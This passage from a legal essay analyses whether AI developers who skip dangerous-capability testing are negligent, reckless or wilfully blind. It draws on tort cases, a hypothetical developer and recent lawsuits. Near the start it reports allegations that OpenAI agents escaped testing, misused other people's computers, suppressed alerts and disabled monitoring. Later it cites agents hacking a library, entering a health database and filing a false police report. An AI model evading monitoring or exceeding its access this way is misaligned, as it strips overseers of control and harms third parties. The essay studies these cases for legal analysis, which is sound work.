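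Wilful blindness comes closest to being relevant in Bonta's claim about the weeks before the attack. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If an engineer saw outgoing traffic from the test environment, guessed what it meant and closed the log without looking further, she may have been wilfully blind. If nobody noticed the traffic, OpenAI was at most negligent. Bonta's wording covers both possibilities, and he will need the company's internal messages to prove wilful blindness.

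OpenAI's agents may have made warning signs harder to see. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent suppressed an alert, no person chose to ignore it. But once OpenAI knew that its agents could do this, it had a reason not to take a lack of alerts as reassurance.

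Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Withholding information from a regulator may be unlawful, but it is not wilful blindness, because the company already has the information.

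OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that the public shares. The unfair-practices claim generally does not depend on what the company knew, but the nuisance claim might. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal required proof that manufacturers had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the hazard. If the courts apply that requirement here, Bonta will probably rely on OpenAI's many public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and on the earlier escapes, and will argue willful blindness only if he cannot prove that anyone understood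 them.

His case could also affect other developers' decisions about testing. A developer might now say that it avoids hacking evaluations because a model could escape during one and attract a lawsuit. As with other dangerous tests, that risk is a reason to make the test safe before running it, not to release the model without it.

### Five developers and a general danger

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to block their development of frontier AI models. The groups say the companies "knowingly" created technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

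Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the developers do not fully understand their systems, but know that the systems do not consistently act as intended and that nobody has a reliable way to control them. This is a claim of actual knowledge about a general danger, rather than deliberate ignorance. Selling the systems despite that knowledge would usually be recklessness.

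Much of the groups' evidence consists of statements by executives. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These warnings are about AI in general, not what a particular model can do. Even if Amodei's figure were about one model, 25% would probably be too low to count as a high probability.

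The groups also list more specific evidence: incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A developer that has investigated such an incident knows what its model did. If the developer then released a similar model and chose not to check whether that model would do the same, its position would be much like Larkfield's. But the groups are asking for an injunction, which concerns future conduct, so they may not have to prove what anyone believed in the past.

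California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so by early December no developer had been required to answer either of the November suits in court.

### Releases without published results

Several developers have released models without publishing safety results at the time. They may still have tested the models, though critics sometimes treat the missing results as proof that they did not. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model, about three weeks later. Google said it had already done safety testing. When xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card, its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published results in August.

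If those statements are accurate, both companies had test results when they released their models, so neither was acting in ignorance. Keeping a result unpublished also doesn't protect a company against a claim that it knew, because a claimant can usually obtain the result through discovery. But when a company publishes no report, outsiders can't tell whether it never tested, tested and found nothing, or found something alarming.

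OpenAI gave a different explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may well have been right, but a developer could misuse such a category. If managers believed a model was dangerous and labelled it minor so that their own policy would not require testing, the label would be good evidence of avoidance.

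In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cyber capability, without protections that the company's framework called for. OpenAI disputes this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). It said the protections applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that this one could not. That defence depends on how well OpenAI tested for that ability. If it ran reasonable tests and sincerely believed the results, it was not wilfully blind, even if it misread its own framework.

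### No record of a test declined for fear of lawsuits

None of these records shows that a developer declined to run a test because the result could count as legal notice. The table lists what each record does show.

| Record | Problem with the testing | Reason alleged or given | State of mind it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's launch | A week instead of months, allegedly | Launching before Google | Recklessness, or blindness if someone already suspected this danger |
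| GPT-4o's self-harm tests | Mostly single questions, allegedly | None established | Negligence before release, actual knowledge later |
| The nine states' suits | Known risks not disclosed, allegedly | Growth and profit | Actual knowledge |
| Hugging Face attack | Poor containment and monitoring | Speed, according to Bonta | Actual knowledge of the danger; blindness only if staff ignored the signs |
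| Suit against five developers | No reliable way to control the models, allegedly | Not specific to any test | Actual knowledge of a general risk |
| Missing reports | Results unpublished at release | Experimental or non-frontier model | Unclear without the results |

Claimants have good reasons to allege knowledge instead of willful blindness. Jurors can follow "they knew and did it anyway" more easily than an argument about what the developer believed was highly probable, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer deliberately avoided learning the truth. OpenAI and its competitors also publish so much about the dangers of their models that claimants can often quote the company itself. Claimants would need the willful blindness doctrine more against a developer that published nothing and tested little, because they would have less to quote.

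The lack of evidence that developers have legal fears is not strong evidence that they have none, because the claimants drafted these complaints before discovery, mostly from press reports, published documents and statements by former staff. Meta's research on children became public because employees came forward. Employees at an AI company could similarly reveal a test plan that includes a cancelled evaluation, or one could emerge through California's demand for OpenAI's internal records.

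## When not testing is reckless or negligent instead

The Raines could win their negligence claim against OpenAI without proving that anyone there suspected GPT-4o was dangerous. Negligence depends on what a careful developer would have done, so it also covers companies whose suspicions were too weak for wilful blindness. Recklessness falls between negligence and wilful blindness, because a reckless manager knows of a serious risk but does not have to think the danger is highly probable.

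Suppose Larkfield has less reason to worry than before. Its last model was far below the biological threshold, and nobody has screened the new one. A careful developer would estimate a 20% chance that the new model has the dangerous ability. Larkfield's managers agree with that estimate and release the model untested.

### Comparing the test with the harm

The best-known test of whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution removes only part of the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the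 probability.

Larkfield could run an uplift trial for $2 million. Suppose that if the model has the ability, there is a 1% chance that somebody uses it to cause a $5 billion disaster. Given a 20% chance that the model has the ability, the expected harm without the trial is 20% × 1% × $5 billion, or $10 million. If running the trial and acting on the result would halve the chance of disaster, the trial would reduce the expected harm by $5 million. That is more than the trial costs, so skipping it is negligent.

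| Chance that the model has the ability | Expected saving from the trial | Negligent to skip it? | Strong enough suspicion for wilful blindness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 million | No | No |
| 20% | $5 million | Yes | Hardly |
| 43% | $10.75 million | Yes | Probably not |
| 75% | $18.75 million | Yes | Probably |

The trial is worth running once the chance reaches 8%, which is far below what "high probability" is likely to mean. Negligence also depends on the chance a careful developer would have estimated, while wilful blindness depends on what the manager herself believed. A manager who sincerely believed the chance was 1% could still be negligent, but she would not be wilfully blind.

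These figures leave out some costs. The trial prevents harm only if Larkfield responds to a bad result. If stronger filters cost $5 million and Larkfield has a 20% chance of needing them, that adds an expected cost of $1 million, and the trial is still worth running. Delay matters more, because if a two-month wait costs Larkfield and its customers $50 million, the trial costs far more than it saves. The customers' losses belong in the calculation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to other people. But Larkfield might avoid most of the delay by releasing the model with strong biology filters and running the trial afterwards.

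Suppose the automated questions cost $10,000, including staff time, and miss so many dangerous models that they cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth. They would still reduce the expected harm by $1 million, a hundred times their cost. Larkfield may have a good defense to a negligence claim for skipping the trial, but it has none for skipping the questions.

Jurors will probably never see this formula. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and they may answer by looking at what other developers did. Failing to follow an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But a developer can follow common practice and still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues,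 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Larkfield therefore could not defend itself by showing that its rivals also skipped the test. The same paper concludes that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

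### Whether the test would have prevented the injury

A claimant must also prove that the negligence caused the injury. Even if Larkfield should have run the trial and its model helped a poisoner, the claimant must show that a trial would have led Larkfield to hold the model back or add safeguards that would have stopped him.

By Larkfield's own figures, the trial would have halved the chance of disaster, so if a disaster happens, there is a 50% chance that the trial would have prevented it. A civil claimant normally has to show that the chance is more than 50%, so on a strict view Larkfield would owe nothing even though it was negligent.

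Courts often relax the rule in such cases. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, jurors may find that the negligence caused it. Skipping a biological test is negligent because it makes biological misuse more likely, so the same reasoning would help Larkfield's claimant. Ramakrishnan expects claimants with strong evidence of carelessness to get the most leeway on causation.

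It may also be harder to hold a developer liable when someone else misuses its system. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI developers have warned about misuse so often that they could hardly call it unforeseeable. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun makers from liability for entirely foreseeable misuse, and might treat AI developers the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding effective safeguards, and a criminal who then uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They think it plausible that existing law would make the company liable.

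### When the same facts are reckless

Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires a known risk that is substantial and unjustifiable, and a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Larkfield's managers knew there was a 20% chance that the model had the ability. Suppose they also knew that, if it did, there was a 1% chance somebody would use it to cause a disaster. The overall chance of disaster was then 0.2%, or one in 500. Whether a risk is substantial depends partly on how bad the harm would be, so a risk of this size can qualify. For example, an airline that knowingly flew passengers in a plane with a one-in-500 chance of crashing would plainly be reckless.

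Whether the risk was justified depends largely on how easily Larkfield could have reduced it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, takes a similar approach in civil cases. It treats a defendant as reckless if he knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to others, and a precaution would have been so small a burden relative to the risk that failing to take it shows indifference.

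Under that test, the managers' mistaken decision to skip the uplift trial looks negligent but probably not reckless, because the trial saves only two and a half times its price and would delay the release. Skipping the automated questions looks reckless, because they save a hundred times their price. If the managers ran the questions properly, got a reassuring result and then skipped the trial, a jury might not even find them negligent. If nobody at Larkfield ever thought that the model might help a poisoner, the company would be negligent but not reckless under the Code, though it could still be reckless under the *Restatement*, which refers to obvious facts.

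A prosecutor or claimant who alleges recklessness does not have to prove that the developer deliberately avoided learning of the risk. The reckless act is releasing the model, and the failure to test is evidence that the risk was unjustified. The dispute between the Seventh and Ninth Circuits over whether inaction can count as avoidance would therefore not matter.

Recklessness is enough for punitive damages in many states and for some crimes. Henderson and colleagues discuss *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts courts upheld a finding of involuntary manslaughter against a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. That offence covers reckless or wanton conduct, including speech. Other courts may not follow the decision, especially when the words came from an AI system.

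### What a manufacturer should have discovered: *Borel v. Fibreboard*

Product-liability law goes further and holds a manufacturer responsible for dangers it would have found by testing. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973; opinion available through Justia), which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Texas law.

Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from the 1930s until 1968. In 1969 doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. Experts had known of the disease since the 1930s, and a 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of it in almost half. No manufacturer had tested how its products affected the people who installed them. The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

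The court rejected this argument and held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert, which means keeping up with research and testing its own product. The amount of research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and a manufacturer cannot wait for others to warn of a danger. Jurors could therefore find that the danger had been foreseeable to companies that had never looked for it.

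The manufacturers did have one reassuring study. In 1945, researchers who examined insulation workers in naval shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to appear. Larkfield would produce equally weak evidence if it asked its model biology questions with the safety filters on.

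Ignorance was a poor defence in *Borel*, but the court did not treat it as knowledge. It asked what the manufacturers should have known, a standard that would not satisfy a statute requiring a defendant to act "knowingly". None of the six remaining manufacturers had tested, yet the jury found four of them negligent and none grossly negligent, so a claimant cannot count on every jury to treat a failure to test as worse than careless.

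The rule also has a limit that could help AI developers. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn of a risk only if the best scientific knowledge of the time made it known or knowable. If evaluators could draw out a model's ability only with tools invented a year after the model's release, the developer could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed it. That defence would fail if biology questions available at release would have exposed the ability.

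*Borel* was also about warnings, and a warning protects someone only if it reaches a person who wants to avoid the danger. A parent could use a warning that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, but a poisoner would welcome the news that a model is good at growing pathogens. Larkfield's victims would do better to argue that the model was defectively designed or that releasing it was negligent.

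Whether *Borel* applies to AI models depends on whether courts treat them as products. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions about software, and courts usually seemed to treat it as a product only when it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. She treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled before trial, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

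Whether a developer had to test could depend on whether a court treats its model as a book or as a product. Henderson and colleagues cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which readers fell ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that wrongly described a deadly species as edible. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Courts have, however, treated aeronautical charts as products. A model that gives instructions for growing a pathogen resembles the book in some ways, but it also resembles the charts because people use it as a tool. It differs from both because only the company that trained it can test it before release.

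Ramakrishnan is unsure whether courts should classify models as products, partly because doing so would leave gaps. If a model used only internally escapes and damages somebody's computers, product liability would not apply because the developer has sold no product. Negligence can cover such damage whether or not the developer sold the model.

### Which laws require testing

If a statute requires testing, there may be no need to argue about whether a careful developer would have tested. Of the main laws and commitments on frontier AI, only the EU's AI Act directly does so. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, so it does not have to prove that the provider suspected a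 problem. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, the code calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning that evaluators tried hard to draw out its abilities. A deliberately weak test would not meet that standard. OpenAI has signed the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow it. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 55. The Act clearly covers models on the EU market, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

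California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report the results when it releases a new frontier model. The statute does not list any tests that the developer must run. If Larkfield commits in its framework to a biological evaluation of every new model, skipping one breaks the law, but skipping one may not if Larkfield commits only to "consider appropriate assessments". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, half the price of Larkfield's trial.

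SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. LawAI points out that these summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less. LawAI wants California to expand the list of incidents that developers must report, and to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them, so that developers do not benefit from failing to notice incidents. It also criticises the law for covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because more efficient training will soon make models below that limit more capable than today's best.

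New York's RAISE Act requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, including the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The duty to have a safety plan is still the core of the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, so no developer can breach it in December 2026. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes the legislature's view that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The wording resembles *Borel*, and a claimant might quote it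 to argue that a careful developer tests more when the possible harm is greater.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so a developer would not break the law just by departing from it. A claimant could still cite the accord in a negligence case, using the reasoning Kierans and colleagues apply to voluntary standards.

| Source of the duty | Does it require testing? | How a breach bears on the avoidance element |
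|---|---|---|
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Yes | Strong evidence if managers knew of the duty and chose to skip the test |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign it | Similar, though signing is voluntary |
| SB 53, California | Only tests that the developer's own framework promises; otherwise disclosure | Strong if the framework promised this test, weak if it was vague |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same as California, from January 2027 | None yet, then the same as California |
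| White House accord | Not as a matter of law, because it is voluntary | Weak by itself, because the company broke no legal duty |

A legal duty to test matters most in the Seventh Circuit, where, under *Macias*, failing to ask can count as avoidance if it violates a duty. No court appears to have decided whether a European duty would count. Even in the Ninth Circuit, a breach is useful evidence, because a company with a compliance department can hardly claim that it never considered testing. But a breach does not prove suspicion. A developer that violates Article 55 because someone lost track of a deadline is not wilfully blind, though it may be fined.

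A statutory breach probably supports a negligence claim more strongly. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when defendants break a statute that protects people against the harm they caused, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

### Whether the law discourages early warnings

It is harder to prove that a developer was wilfully blind if it never screened its models, so treating a refusal to test as knowledge could discourage developers from running even cheap early screens.

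Henderson and colleagues make a related argument about human feedback. Developers pay people to rate or correct a model's answers, then train the model on those judgements. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also creates records showing that the company knew its model could produce them. Henderson and colleagues warn that where liability requires recklessness or worse, developers might try to escape it by not inquiring into what their models say or why.

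They see the same problem in Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A company may keep that protection if its model only quotes other people's text, but may lose it if it trains the model to write something safer, because the new words are partly the company's own. They propose that a developer never face greater liability for trying in good faith to remove harmful output.

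Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues more generally that the companies best placed to foresee what an AI system will do have the least incentive to find out. Ramakrishnan agrees that lawsuits contribute to this. A company can use its test records to prove that it was careful, but claimants can use the same records to prove that the model was dangerous and that the company knew.

The objection is persuasive if wilful blindness is the only rule, but much weaker if negligence also applies. Henderson and colleagues note that companies still have a reason to prevent harm because doing so may count as reasonable care. Larkfield cannot escape negligence by keeping its suspicion at 20%, because skipping the trial was already negligent at any level above 8%, leaving delay aside. Avoiding the questions to stay at 20% would make the case against it worse, because asking them was the cheapest precaution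 available.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability, which holds developers liable for all harm however careful they were, could weaken the incentive to take care against disasters too large for the company to pay for. Suppose Larkfield's assets are worth $1.5 billion, the most it can lose. Releasing the model untested gives it a 0.2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3 million. Under strict liability, the trial would halve the expected loss, saving Larkfield $1.5 million, which is less than the trial's $2 million cost. Under negligence, a company that runs the trial and acts on the result owes nothing, provided jurors agree that it was careful, so the trial saves Larkfield the full $3 million. If Larkfield were liable only for what it actually knew, the trial would save it nothing.

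Developers can still benefit somewhat from ignorance under negligence law. A developer that knew of a danger can face punitive damages or criminal charges that a merely careless one would not. A developer also pays damages only if somebody can trace the harm to its model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to let people download its model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, its logs may contain proof that an attacker used it. That proof is much harder to find once people have downloaded the model, so a company can reduce its risk of liability by choosing the more dangerous form of release.

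Ramakrishnan suggests letting a claimant take a case to a jury without other evidence of negligence if a model does something that would be a serious crime or wrong for a human, such as urging a user to commit suicide. Test records would then be more valuable to developers, because a developer without them would have little to defend itself with. The change would help a claimant less against Larkfield, whose model did what the poisoner asked, unless a court thought users and the public clearly expected the model to refuse.

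A duty to test reduces the reward for ignorance more directly, because a regulator can punish the missing test before anyone is hurt. It works best if the developer does not choose the test. Under SB 53, a company worried about lawsuits can write a vague framework, while Article 55 and a "fully elicited" standard leave less room for vagueness. Rane would require tests and judge developers by how diligently they ran them. Ramakrishnan would give government officials or independent experts the legal power to check that developers are investigating properly, and suggests extra damages for companies that cause harm without hiring independent evaluators.

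The objection is a good reason not to lower the level of suspicion required for wilful blindness. If a court treated a 20% suspicion as knowledge, a developer that stopped testing after one ambiguous screen could face the same charge as one that knew its model was dangerous. A court can instead consider whether the first developer was negligent or reckless, without treating its doubt as knowledge.
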